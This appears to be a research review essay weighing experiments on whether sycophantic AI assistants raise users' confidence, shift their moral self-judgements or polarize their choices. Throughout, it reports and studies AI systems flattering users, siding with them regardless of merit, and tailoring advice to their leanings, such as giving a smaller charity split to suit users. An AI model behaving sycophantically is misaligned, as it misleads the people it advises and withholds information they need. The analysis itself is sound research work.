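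After an agreeing reply, people gave nearly the same ratings whether the conflict was their own or a stranger's. After a critical reply, people imagining a conflict ended up on the "wrong" side of the scale, while people discussing their own stayed slightly above the middle. This is roughly what we would expect if people resist blame for things they have actually done, although the two experiments also differed in the stories used and in whether people could respond to the assistant.

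### Agreement plus disagreement

Neither experiment had a group that received no advice, and participants rated themselves only after the reply. The gaps of 2.07 and 1.03 points therefore combine the effect of hearing "you were right" with the effect of hearing "you were wrong".

A hypothetical woman who didn't invite her brother to her party would rate herself 4.7 without any chat, 5.2 after agreement and 4.2 after criticism, so each assistant moves her rating by half a point. But the one-point gap between the two assistants would be the same if her rating without a chat were 5.2 and only criticism changed it, or if it were 4.2 and only agreement changed it. Sycophancy would account for the whole gap only in the last case.

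In the live chats, the agreeing assistant mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, while the critical assistant did so much more often. A user who reads why her brother might feel hurt learns something or is reminded of it. As with gun control, part of the gap may come from what the agreeing assistant left out.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, explaining that people often took "neutral" replies as implied approval. This is plausible, because someone who asks "Was I wrong?" and gets a list of tips for the next family dinner may conclude that they weren't wrong. If so, even a neutral assistant may endorse people a little, and comparing it with a sycophantic one would understate the effect of agreement. There may be no perfectly neutral way to respond in a conversation about blame, but that doesn't make a critical assistant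 a substitute for a neutral one.

### Wrong by whose standard?

For the imagined conflicts, a judgment counted as wrong if it disagreed with the top comment on the Reddit post, which stood for the verdict of Reddit's readers. By that standard, people ended up on the correct side of the scale on average after the critical reply and on the incorrect side after the sycophantic one.

How much that counts for depends on how good the verdict is. A top comment is the one readers liked best, so it can hide a good deal of disagreement. The researchers also chose posts on which GPT-4o and the top comment disagreed, which may have favoured harder cases. In the Christmas story, some people would say the brother was at fault, since he passed on news he had been asked to keep quiet. But Cheng and colleagues used the judgements of paid online workers to check their wider findings on how often models side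 with blamed users, and the pattern held. That makes it less likely that Reddit's users are unusual in how they judge these conflicts, though agreement among people doesn't make a judgement about the Christmas story a fact.

No verdict established who was right in the real conflicts. The researchers sought out morally ambiguous situations in which a reasonable person could take either side, partly so that participants' views could change. They then randomly assigned the assistant to approve or disapprove. Some users were presumably in the right, so the agreeing assistant judged them correctly and the critical one was talking them into guilt they didn't deserve. The gap of 1.03 points is good evidence that people's moral view of themselves shifts with the assistant's opinion, but it can't show that agreement made anyone more mistaken.

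The rating isn't quite a measure of confidence either. A man can be completely sure that he was half to blame, and choose 4. If he chooses 5 after the chat, he has changed his opinion of what he did, but he may be more or less sure of the new opinion than he was of the old one. People in the imagined conflicts had first seen the story only minutes before, so they had hardly any earlier belief to strengthen. The reply may have helped them form a view, as the AI's answers did in the film questions. The political experiments give better evidence about confidence because they measured certainty separately, both before and after the chat.

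Political opinions pose a different problem, because the majority view wouldn't show who was right even if the researchers knew it. If 60% of Americans supported a gun law, that wouldn't make the other 40% mistaken.

One way to look for error without knowing who is right is to look at both sides together. An agreeing assistant tells supporters of gun control that the evidence favours them and tells opponents the same. If supporters become surer that a certain law would save lives and opponents become surer that it wouldn't, one of those groups must be moving away from the truth. Naveed and Fain's test of presenting a conflict from both sides uses similar reasoning. This method works only for the factual part of a dispute. Two people can accept the same figures on gun deaths and still weigh safety and liberty differently, and neither makes a factual error by feeling more strongly about it.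 The ratings in these experiments covered the whole attitude, so they can't separate factual beliefs from values.

The other way is to ask whether the chat gave people a good reason to become surer. An assistant instructed to affirm everyone would agree whether or not they were right, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives them no such reason. By this standard, a person can go wrong by becoming surer of something true. The standard is demanding, but it's probably the best one available for opinions. It's harder to apply to the 4.04-point rise in certainty, because the assistant also supplied facts, and a true fact can be a reason to change one's mind even if the assistant chose it to please. People should have discounted those facts, since the assistant would have left out any that pointed the other way, but nobody knows how large a rise would still have been reasonable.

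### A neutral comparison finds no extra blame

Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic assistant with one that took no side in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more than people who had used the neutral one, and they were no worse at considering that person's perspective. The conflict results would be much stronger if they had held up in this comparison.

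The researchers tested this because people who used the sycophantic assistant in their longer study had become less satisfied with their social lives. One possible explanation was that the assistant had turned them against their friends and relatives, but the experiment did not support it. Two of the researchers, Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, had also led the earlier conflict experiments, so it is hard to attribute the result to a rival team's bias.

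Both teams used GPT-4o, so the choice of model can't easily account for the difference. The comparison assistants, however, were very different. Cheng and colleagues compared an assistant that approved of the user with one that condemned them. Ibrahim and colleagues first had the model respond without instructions to take a side. They expected an uninstructed model to lean towards the user, so they used a second pass to remove any validating language.

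The two teams also measured different things, so both results could be correct. Sycophancy could make people feel more in the right without making them harsher about anyone else. For example, a woman may decide that she did nothing wrong in leaving her brother off the guest list and still not blame him for being upset. Still, it would be a little surprising if the two judgments were unrelated, because an assistant that tells someone they acted reasonably in a quarrel often implies that the other person didn't.

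Sample size is unlikely to be the problem. Cheng and colleagues' margin of error for the live chats implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so their 1.03-point gap is roughly 0.6 SD. If agreement produced half of this gap, and moves blame as much as it moves self-approval, its effect on blame would be about 0.3 SD. An experiment with 1,099 people divided evenly between two assistants would miss an effect that size less than 1% of the time. A much smaller effect, of perhaps 0.1 SD, could easily have gone undetected.

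So either agreement affects how people judge themselves much more than how they judge the other person, or a good part of the gap in the earlier experiments came from the assistant that condemned participants. The second explanation seems likelier because the two assistants in those experiments behaved so differently. But if people tend to take a neutral reply as approval, some of the effect of agreement could have been present in both of Ibrahim and colleagues' groups, and comparing the groups would not have detected it.

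## The opposing case that AI advice informs more than it flatters

A chatbot can favour its user's side and still leave the user better informed. A couple who like the idea of a fixed-rate mortgage might ask a chatbot about it and get five reasons in favour and three against. They had probably thought of most of the five already, since those were why they liked the idea, but they may never have heard of one of the reasons against, the fee for repaying early. The three reasons against could therefore affect their decision more than the five in favour.

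Conlon and Schwardmann offer this as one reason why the information in AI advice could outweigh the flattery. They also suggest that a little validation may make people more willing to listen, and that users may have learned to discount an assistant's enthusiasm, as they do an advertisement's. Their claim covers only current levels of sycophancy and does not imply that sycophancy is harmless. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports a broader argument from the Financial Times' data editor, that AI tends to move people towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement.

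Few players with a default assistant found the rule in Batista and Griffiths' number game, but the chatbot contributed little except the examples it selected. Most real advice also contains facts and reasons, which can help offset a biased selection of examples.

### Thirty decisions and a three-minute chat

Conlon and Schwardmann took nearly all their tasks from an earlier economics project, which had collected most of them from leading researchers in the field. This reduced the risk of choosing, even unintentionally, tasks that suited their hypothesis. Participants split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger, forecast a company's earnings, or rated a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. In 24 of the 30 tasks, their choices could affect real payments.

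The 1,510 participants, all American adults, each completed ten tasks. For each task, they answered two comprehension questions, then clicked one of two buttons to show which way they were leaning. The researchers randomly assigned tasks to come with no chat, a default-style assistant or a more sycophantic one. Everyone did at least three tasks of each kind, so the researchers could compare the same person across conditions as well as compare different people.

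Each chat began with a ready-made message that described the problem and stated the person's leaning. Participants could edit the message, but about 86% of the time they sent it unchanged. Chats lasted three minutes on average, and the assistant wrote around 160 words in total. Half of the chats used GPT-5.2 and half used the older GPT-4o. The default-style instructions were to have a friendly, concise conversation. The more sycophantic version added one line instructing the assistant to help users feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

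To measure how sycophantic the assistants were, the researchers listed 201 arguments that might come up, each favouring one side of a task, and had another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, record which ones the assistant raised. Its judgements matched human raters' 79% of the time, slightly more often than the human raters matched each other. The default-style assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it gave were on the user's side. With the extra line, those figures rose to 59 points and 77%.

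### How far apart opposite leanings end up

Conlon and Schwardmann measure polarization, which they define as the gap between the average choices of people who leaned opposite ways. If agreement pushes everyone further the way they already leaned, the gap should widen.

One of their tasks involves two bags of marbles. In the Red Bag, 60% of the marbles are red, and in the Blue Bag, 40% are red. Someone picks a bag, with the Blue Bag twice as likely to be picked, and draws a red marble from it. The task is to estimate how likely it is that the marble came from the Red Bag.

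If this happened 300 times, the Blue Bag would come up 200 times and yield 80 red marbles, while the Red Bag would come up 100 times and yield 60. So 60 of the 140 red marbles would come from the Red Bag, and the right answer is 43%. People who think only about the marble's colour will say 60% and lean towards the Red Bag, 27 points higher than those who think only about the Blue Bag's head start, who will say 33% and lean towards the Blue Bag.

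An assistant that echoes the first group will emphasize the red marble, but if it also mentions the head start, some people in that group will lower their answers. Some people in the second group may raise theirs once the assistant points out what a red marble suggests. If the effect here were as large as the average across all thirty tasks, the first group's answer would fall to about 57% and the second group's would rise to about 36%, leaving a gap of 21 points.

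In this example, both groups move closer to the truth, but a smaller gap doesn't always mean better answers. In another task, people divide a budget between milk and juice, and the best choice is to spend 67% on milk. Someone who leaned towards milk and had already chosen 67% would do worse by moving towards juice. Other tasks, such as deciding what to give a stranger, have no correct answer. A smaller gap therefore shows that the assistant did not push people further in the direction they were leaning, but not that it improved their judgement.

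### The gap shrank

After a chat with the default-style assistant, the gap was 0.22 SD smaller than with no chat, a reduction of about a fifth. It shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. It widened by an amount close to statistical significance in only one task, which was about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

The more sycophantic assistant removed nearly all of this shrinkage, leaving the gap about the same as with no chat. Sycophancy therefore did affect people, but even heavy sycophancy did not push their choices further apart than they would have been without AI.

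The figure of 0.22 SD is probably somewhat too large. Three of the tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating with a partner or not. Someone who leans towards cooperating and would have cooperated anyway can't move further in that direction, so any change in their choice narrows the gap. When the researchers used people's certainty instead of their choices for these three tasks, the shrinkage fell to 0.13 SD, which was still significant. By that measure, the gap in the moral tasks shrank by only 0.07 SD, too little to distinguish from no change. These tasks are the experiment's closest match to the personal conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, though the difference between moral and other tasks could be due to chance.

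Few researchers predicted the result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 84.7% correctly predicted that the assistant would be sycophantic. 82.3% said that if it was, the gap would widen. Only six experts predicted both that the gap would shrink and that sycophancy would work against the shrinkage. The survey makes it hard to argue that the researchers picked tasks where everyone already knew AI would be harmless, though it can't show that the experiment is right.

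### Why information is a plausible explanation

The gap shrank less in tasks where more of the assistant's arguments supported the user's side, so extra time to think during a chat can't easily explain the result. This finding also counts against the idea that people noticed the flattery and reacted against it, because more sycophancy should then have shrunk the gap further.

The balance of arguments also predicted people's choices better than the assistant's level of agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. This fits the political experiments, where one-sided facts seemed to influence people and validation alone did not. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from spoken conversations about feminism between 616 people and an AI. Social sycophancy (in this study, how the assistant accommodated the user, as distinct from its arguments)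 affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with changes in their opinions. However, nearly every conversation included it, so there were few without it for comparison.

A donation experiment gives the view more mixed support. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. In 87% of chats with an AI adviser, the AI affirmed the user's plan. People who talked to the AI gave £25.80 on average, compared with £30.40 among those who had no advice, a difference that could be due to chance. So a sycophantic adviser did not clearly distort the decision, although the experiment could have missed an effect of a few pounds.

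However, when the researchers asked the AI directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, while the amounts it suggested to users averaged £36.70. Maier and colleagues attribute this difference to the AI accommodating the user's perspective. If an AI can change its advice this much to suit users, they may never receive some of the information that is supposed to outweigh the flattery.

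People can also follow advice without learning from it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent. At several points, a coin flip decided which of two defensible methods the agent would favour, and the specialists chose that method 86% of the time. Because the agent's preference was random, they can't have learned from it which method was better. Similarly, a smaller gap in the tasks with no correct answer could mean that people had learned something or that they had deferred to a confident adviser.

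### Surer of what?

The seven tasks with a correct answer give better evidence of learning. On these tasks, people who used the default-style assistant became both more confident in their final choice and more accurate.

That measure of certainty concerns the final choice, which may differ from the one a person was leaning towards. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked how sure people were that the right answer lay on one side of a fixed line. Suppose a woman with $3 would have sent $2 to a stranger, but sends $1.60 after the chat. She may be more certain of $1.60 than she was of $2, yet less confident in her original leaning, that the right amount is above $1.50.

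An appendix table compares this second kind of confidence between people who leaned opposite ways. If a chat makes both groups surer of their original side, the gap between them widens. These are the results for both assistants, in standard deviations, after adjusting for differences between people and between tasks:

| Change compared with no chat | Default-style assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
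|---|---|---|
| Gap in choices | −0.21 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Gap in confidence about the original leaning | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.12 |
| Certainty in the final choice, tasks with a correct answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty in the final choice, other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| Size of errors, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.04 (not significant) |

The default-style column is the best evidence for this view. Chatting with an ordinary assistant did not make people surer of the side they started on, and the margin of error rules out an increase of more than about 0.03 SD. This result is based on ten thousand decisions and is much more precise than the number game's estimate for its default assistant.

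The other column is less comforting. The more sycophantic assistant did make people surer of their original leaning, even though it left the gap in choices about where it would have been without a chat. An experiment that recorded only choices would have missed this. The effect is small. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, each group would have become about two points surer of its side. Still, the pattern is the one that worries critics of sycophancy, with certainty rising at least as much as it did with the ordinary assistant and accuracy probably improving less. (Without the adjustments, errors fell by 0.10 SD, so the evidence on accuracy is shakier than the evidence on confidence.)

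### People who started on the wrong side

All these figures average people who leaned the right way with those who leaned the wrong way. The paper doesn't report the two groups separately, although the second group matters most to the question of false beliefs.

Average error can fall even if most of that second group grow surer of their mistake. Suppose ten people in the marble task lean towards red and would have answered 60% without a chat. If three of them take the Blue Bag's higher starting probability into account and give the correct answer of 43%, the average error falls from 17 points to about 12, even if the other seven stay at 60% and feel surer.

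Nothing in the paper shows that this happened. If the default-style assistant had made most people who started on the wrong side surer of it, either those who started on the right side would have become less sure or the gap in confidence would have widened. Either result would be odd for an assistant that reduced errors. It seems more likely that the average person with a wrong leaning moved towards the truth. These numbers still don't rule out a minority who became surer of their mistakes, or a few tasks where most people did.

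The closest thing to a direct test compares people who got at least one comprehension question wrong on the first try (9.3% of cases) with everyone else. With the default-style assistant, the gap shrank by 0.36 SD in the first group and 0.19 SD in the second. This is consistent with the assistant helping confused people most, but the difference could be chance, and misreading the instructions isn't the same as leaning the wrong way.

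The experiment recorded the data needed for a proper test. In the marble task, "probably the Red Bag" is the wrong leaning, so a researcher could compare the later confidence of people who chose it and then had a chat with that of people who chose it and did not. Conlon and Schwardmann released the paper through the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply or a reanalysis of this kind.

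### Would other assistants do the same?

The result from two OpenAI models would matter less if other assistants were far more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and counted the arguments in each first reply. Every model favoured the user's side. About 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's default-style assistant, and all 54 were less sycophantic than the version with the extra line. Sycophancy had not risen significantly since 2024.

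First replies don't show how a model behaves once a user starts arguing with it, and the comparison doesn't cover models released after the paper's May 2026 date. But the comparison makes the default-style column of the table a better guide to ordinary use than the other column, at least for decisions like these.

Companies could still make their assistants more sycophantic if customers wanted that, but participants rated the more sycophantic assistant as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the default-style one. In Naveed and Fain's study, people liked the two sycophantic assistants no better than the default, but they rated the assistant told to put accuracy first lowest for respect and satisfaction. Customers may therefore neither push companies to add sycophancy nor reward them for removing it.

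### Fresh problems and old beliefs

People in this experiment had usually formed their leaning about which bag a marble came from only a moment before the chat. The steak cook, by contrast, may have believed for twenty years that searing seals in the juices, told friends so and cooked accordingly.

Correcting the cook also differs from most of the thirty tasks, where the assistant can add a missing consideration without telling anyone they are wrong. It can call the stock fund a sensible choice and then mention that prices sometimes fall. But the cook needs to know that his belief is false, and an assistant can't tell him that while agreeing with him. The argument that information outweighs flattery is therefore much weaker when the assistant has to choose between them than when it can offer both in one reply.

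*Just the Facts* (2026) examines conversations in which an AI counters people's belief in conspiracy theories with reasons and evidence, and their belief falls. This supports the idea that information from an AI can change even long-held convictions. But researchers told the AI to argue back, so the conversations can't show how often an ordinary assistant would do so unasked. When Rathje and colleagues tested a default assistant on political views, it had no significant effect on how extreme those views were.

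Three minutes is also a short time for a belief to grow. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses simulations to show how a user and a sycophantic chatbot could drift towards a false belief over many exchanges, as each validating reply shapes what the user says next. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had up to seven chats in about an hour, and the shrinkage was no weaker in the last five tasks than in the first five. It was also greater among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users. Both findings count against the idea that experience with AI makes people easier to mislead. But every chat was about a new problem, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when someone repeatedly returns to the same belief.

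Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects tied to a person's identity or self-image. They leave it to later research to find where the benefits of information stop outweighing the effects of flattery.

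## Does agreement raise confidence, or does disagreement lower it?

When people end up more confident in a false belief after talking to an assistant that agrees than to one that disagrees, agreement may have raised their confidence, disagreement may have lowered it, or both. Critics of sycophancy could see the gap as the harm done by agreement, while someone who thinks information outweighs flattery could see it mostly as evidence that correction works. The cause also matters to developers. If agreement raises confidence, an assistant that stays neutral would remove the harm. But if agreement only leaves people as sure as they were, a neutral assistant may do no better, and only one that points out mistakes would help.

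### The number game, taken apart

In Batista and Griffiths' number game, confidence rose by 9.5 points when the chatbot's examples fitted the player's guess and fell by 20.6 points when they contradicted it. The gap is 9.5 − (−20.6) = 30.1 points, and the fall makes up 20.6 / 30.1 of it, or about two thirds. The same sum for other pairs of groups gives different answers:

| Groups compared | Gap in confidence | Share of the gap that is a fall |
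|---|---|---|
| Fitting examples and contradicting examples | 30.1 points | 68% |
| The same, counting only players who never found the rule | 26.3 points | 60% |
| Default assistant and contradicting examples | 26.0 points | 79% |
| Default assistant and random examples | 62.2 points | 91% |

The bottom row shows the largest difference in confidence that Batista and Griffiths report between two groups (*d* = 1.92). Hardly any of that difference comes from the default assistant making people more confident.

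The game makes confidence easier to lower than to raise, though. A single example can refute a rule, but no number of fitting examples can prove one, so even a perfect reasoner would lose more confidence from a contradiction than she gained from a confirmation. Players' average starting confidence must also have been about 57 or higher, which left more room on the scale to fall than to rise. Agreement looks less weak when each change is measured as a share of the room available. If the average start was 60, confidence could rise by at most 40 points but fall by 60, so the rise used up 24% of the available room and the fall 34%. If it was 68, each used up about 30%.

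Both figures also measure change from the player's own first rating. The game had no control group that played without the chat, so nobody knows how far confidence would have drifted if players had just looked at 2-4-6 and rated their guess three times. If confidence would have risen by 4 points anyway, fitting examples raised it by only 5.5 points and contradicting ones lowered it by 24.6.

Losing confidence was the right response for players whose guess had just failed. So the confirming chatbot raised its players' confidence by about ten points and also prevented a warranted drop of about twenty points. It is to blame for that missed correction only if the player would otherwise have checked the guess, for example by trying it on a sceptical friend.

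### A more even split on gun control

The first political experiment in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* has a better baseline, because one group chatted about pets. Attitude extremity rose by 2.68 points with the agreeing assistant and fell by 2.28 points with the disagreeing one, so the rise accounts for 54% of the roughly 5-point gap between them. Certainty also rose with the agreeing assistant and fell with the disagreeing one.

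The pets group didn't talk about guns, so the rise might have come from discussing the subject at all. But people with the disagreeing assistant discussed it too, and their attitudes became less extreme. Suppose that any chat about guns changes extremity by *c* points, and that taking the user's side adds *s* points while opposing it subtracts the same amount. Then:

*c* + *s* = 2.68

*c* − *s* = −2.28

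This gives *c* = 0.2 and *s* = 2.48, so discussing guns would have had almost no effect by itself. This calculation assumes that agreement and disagreement have equally strong effects, which may be false. Even so, a general boost from chatting can't explain both results.

These experiments are the best evidence that agreement raises confidence, at least when the assistant has instructions to agree and supplies facts for the user's side. The split between the two effects may be more even than in the number game because no single fact can refute support for gun control the way 2-8-14 refutes "going up by two".

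### Four assistants and two tests

Naveed and Fain's opinion study seems at first to support both answers. Its 200 participants held 597 discussions with GPT-5.4-mini about social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The "objective" assistant had instructions to push back on false claims and poor reasoning, and to change its position only when the user gave it a genuine reason. At the other extreme, the strongly sycophantic assistant had instructions never to tell users they were wrong and to back down whenever they objected.

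Confidence rose by an average of 0.382 points, and the rise did not differ significantly between the four assistants (*p* = 0.298). The researchers also examined how often confidence fell. The counts below are the whole numbers that fit their published percentages.

| Assistant | Discussions after which confidence fell | Discussions after which the opinion moved away from neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 13.9% (22 of 158) | 19.0% |
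| Default | 3.6% (5 of 138) | 28.3% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 7.0% (11 of 157) | 28.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9.7% (14 of 144) | 26.4% |

Naveed and Fain estimate that the odds of a fall in confidence were 5.1 times as high with the objective assistant as with the default one, after adjusting for topic and people's starting opinions. The uncertainty range is about 2 to 14.

Two groups can have the same average change in confidence even if confidence falls more often in one, because rises and falls cancel out in an average. Suppose there are 100 discussions with each assistant. With the objective one, confidence rises one step in 52 discussions, falls one step in 14, and doesn't change in the rest. With the default one, it rises one step in 42, falls one step in 4, and doesn't change in the rest. The average change is +0.38 steps in both groups, although falls are more than three times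 as common with the objective assistant. One might expect roughly this pattern from an assistant that judges arguments on their merits, since it would unsettle people with weak arguments and reassure people with strong ones.

It's also possible that the averages did differ but the study was too small to detect it. If the objective assistant's only effect was to turn 10 in every 100 discussions from "no change" into a one-step fall, the average would drop by only 0.1 points. Each assistant had about 50 users. If changes in confidence had a standard deviation of 0.75 points and each person's three discussions had moderately similar results, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points between two assistants, which is most of the average rise. Under those assumptions, even if agreement had caused half of that rise, the study would more likely than not have missed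 it. The paper doesn't report the average change for each assistant, so we can't tell which account is right.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's much larger experiment, a more sycophantic assistant raised certainty by at most 0.07 SD more than the default-style assistant did. A difference that small would have been undetectable here.

The count of falls is fragile. Confidence fell in 52 discussions in total, and the overall test across the four assistants narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of outcomes tested (*p* = 0.056). The strongly sycophantic assistant's result is also hard to square with the idea that disagreement lowers confidence. On that explanation it should have had the fewest falls, but its rate was nearly three times the default's, and its difference from the objective assistant could easily be chance. The striking contrast in this study therefore depends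 partly on the default assistant's very low count of five discussions, which may have been luck.

Still, the table shows no evidence that a more sycophantic assistant made people more certain or more extreme than the default assistant did, though the default already agreed with users often.

Having to explain their views may also have raised participants' confidence in all four groups, whatever the assistant wrote. A filter rejected messages like "I agree" when they came without a reason, so participants had to contribute arguments, examples or questions of their own. The instructions also asked them to finish by explaining where they stood. Someone who has spent several messages defending a four-day week may well feel surer about it, even if the replies were bland.

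### A lift from AI help of any kind

Two experiments suggest that almost any help from an AI makes people more confident, even when its answers aren't tailored to please them. If so, part of the rise in confidence after an agreeing reply is not caused by the agreement.

Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, gave 342 Chinese undergraduates 24 multiple-choice tasks, such as solving short probability problems and judging whether a claim was credible. Students picked an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A third then answered again. Before answering again, the others pasted the question into ChatGPT (running GPT-5.4) with a standard request to choose the best option, and could ask up to two follow-up questions. ChatGPT therefore gave its first answer without being told which option the student had chosen.

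| Group | First confidence | Final confidence | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66.9 | 68.4 | 65.8% |
| ChatGPT | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.4% |
| ChatGPT and reflection questions | 66.7 | 72.3 | 75.1% |

Final confidence was 7.7 points higher with ChatGPT than without it. Students in the no-AI group simply answered twice, and their confidence rose by only 1.5 points. A political opinion might drift more than that, but this small rise makes it less likely that repetition alone explains the larger rises elsewhere.

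Most of the extra confidence was justified, because students who used ChatGPT were also right more often. Their average overconfidence was 3.7 points, compared with 2.6 for students who worked alone. But ChatGPT was wrong on about a third of the tasks, and students in the plain ChatGPT group accepted its wrong answers 62.4% of the time. The reflection group had to answer three questions before finalising each choice, including "What would make me reject the ChatGPT recommendation?" They accepted wrong advice 39.7% of the time, and their confidence rose less. Prompting people to test an assistant's advice can therefore limit their confidence even if the assistant doesn't disagree with them.

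Some of Ren's figures are inconsistent. Given how often ChatGPT was wrong and how many of its errors students accepted, the students could have reached 72.4% accuracy only if their final answers matched ChatGPT's on at least 80% of tasks. The paper reports 59%. This discrepancy may not affect the confidence ratings, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

The other experiment, reported in *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), asked 124 Americans to judge political slant. Each person read three short news extracts, labelled them left, centre or right, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw a label and an explanation from GPT-4o, which had not seen their choices, and gave their own labels and confidence ratings again. Average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75.

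The researchers compared the AI's labels with the usual slant of each article's publisher, a conventional stand-in for the article's own slant. Two trained annotators matched the publishers' labels 90% and 82% of the time. Participants' confidence rose by 0.46 points when the AI's label matched the publisher's and by 0.45 when it didn't. Participants matched the publishers' labels 47% of the time both before and after the AI's help, so they became more confident but no more accurate by this standard.

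This study had no group that reread the articles without AI, so rereading could account for some of the rise. If rereading had the same effect as answering twice had on Ren's students, it would explain about a fifth of the rise.

GPT-4o happened to agree with 61% of participants' first labels. This sincere agreement probably caused part of the rise in confidence, and some of that would be reasonable, because an independent second opinion is real evidence. But Wang and colleagues' main results group confidence by whether the AI matched the publisher. Grouping it by whether the AI matched the *participant* would better show the effect of agreement. If the 39% who saw a different label also became more confident, agreement can't be the whole explanation.

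The rises in these studies look similar as percentages of each scale's full range. Confidence rose by 9.6% in Naveed and Fain's discussions, 8.9% among Ren's students who used ChatGPT without the reflection questions, 7.7% in the news study, and 9.5% among players of the number game who saw only fitting examples. The similarity may be a coincidence, because a step on a five-point scale isn't necessarily equal to 25 points out of 100, and the tasks have little in common. Even so, a rise of eight to ten points after an agreeing chat is weak evidence that agreement raises confidence, because confidence rises about as much when the AI doesn't know what people think.

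### When the balanced assistant moves people

The studies so far mostly combine agreement with praise. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied the two separately, so their study can show whether either one pushes people further in the direction they already lean. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o for about six minutes. For half of the participants, the assistant adapted to their opinion, stressing only the benefits when talking to supporters and only the risks when talking to sceptics. For the other half, it kept giving both sides. Within each half, the assistant was warm and full of praise with some participants and neutral in tone with others. All versions of the assistant drew on the same collection of articles.

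Participants rated their attitudes before and after on a seven-point scale. They did not rate their confidence, so this study can only bear on the question indirectly. Overall, attitudes did not change significantly. In an exploratory analysis, Sun and Wang counted how many people who started on one side either stayed where they were or moved further out, which they call reinforcement:

| Assistant | Stayed put or moved further out | Average change |
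|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the user, with praise | 67.9% | 0.34 |
| Adapted to the user, neutral tone | 72.9% | 0.40 |
| Gave both sides, with praise | 60.4% | 0.45 |
| Gave both sides, neutral tone | 57.1% | 0.45 |

The percentages for the adapting assistants may be higher only because fewer people moved back towards the middle, since "reinforcement" includes people who didn't move at all. They therefore don't establish that agreement entrenches opinions. The last column is consistent with this explanation, because the average change was slightly larger with the balanced assistants. If the explanation is right, arguments from the other side made some people's opinions less extreme, while agreement left opinions unchanged. With around fifty people in each group, the differences could also be chance.

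Praise had no consistent effect. It was associated with less reinforcement when the assistant adapted to the user and slightly more when it gave both sides. One man whose assistant adapted to him in a neutral tone thought it agreed with him because he "was making good points". Sun and Wang describe comments like his as a sign that agreement boosts confidence, but they found only six such comments.

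### The main studies by comparison group

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because many of them compared agreement with different things.

| Study | Comparison | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Player's own first rating | Up with fitting examples, down about twice as far with contradicting ones |
| Rathje and colleagues | Chat about pets | Certainty up with agreement, down with disagreement |
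| Cheng and colleagues | Critical assistant | People felt more in the right after agreement; rise and fall can't be separated |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral and challenging assistants | Certainty no different from neutral, higher than with challenge |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Certainty in the final choice up with both assistants, by slightly more with the sycophantic one |
| Naveed and Fain | Default assistant, and own first rating | Up on average; falls more common with the objective assistant |
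| Ren | No AI | Up with ChatGPT, by less with reflection questions |
| Wang and colleagues | Own first rating | Up whether or not the AI matched the publisher's label |
| Sun and Wang | Balanced assistant | No clear change in attitudes; confidence not measured |

In every study that included a challenging or contradicting assistant and measured confidence separately, people ended up less confident with that assistant than with an agreeing one. The evidence that agreement raises confidence more than a neutral chat does is much weaker. The political experiments come closest to showing this, but their baseline is a chat about another subject, and the one comparison with a neutral assistant found no difference in certainty. I therefore expect agreement to raise most people's confidence by a few points out of 100, and a good correction to lower it by more.

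### An experiment that would separate the two

Four groups would be enough. Everyone would answer a factual question and rate their confidence, and the researchers would then assign them at random to one of these:

- a no-chat control that waits a few minutes and answers again
- a neutral assistant that presents facts on both sides without giving a verdict
- an agreeing assistant that presents the same facts and tells the user they are right
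- a challenging assistant that presents the same facts and tells the user they are wrong

Suppose confidence rose by 2 points with no chat, 5 with the neutral assistant and 9 with the agreeing one, and fell by 4 with the challenging one. Talking to an AI would then add 3 points (5 − 2), agreement would add another 4 (9 − 5), and disagreement would take away 9 (5 − (−4)). An experiment with only the agreeing and challenging assistants would show only the 13-point difference between them, not how much came from agreement and how much from disagreement. Researchers need the no-chat group as well as the neutral one because some people take a neutral reply as quiet approval.

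Holding the facts constant would show how a bare verdict affects confidence. To test the effect of one-sided evidence, the researchers could add two assistants that give no verdict, one presenting only facts that support the user's answer and the other only facts against it.

The questions would need known answers, so that the researchers could look separately at people who started out wrong. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 SD between two groups requires about 800 people in each. That would fall to about 400 if first ratings predicted final ones well (a correlation of 0.7). But if only 40% of people get a question wrong at the start, each group needs about 1,000 people to yield 400 with a false belief, or 4,000 across all four groups. Giving each person several questions, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, would reduce the total considerably.

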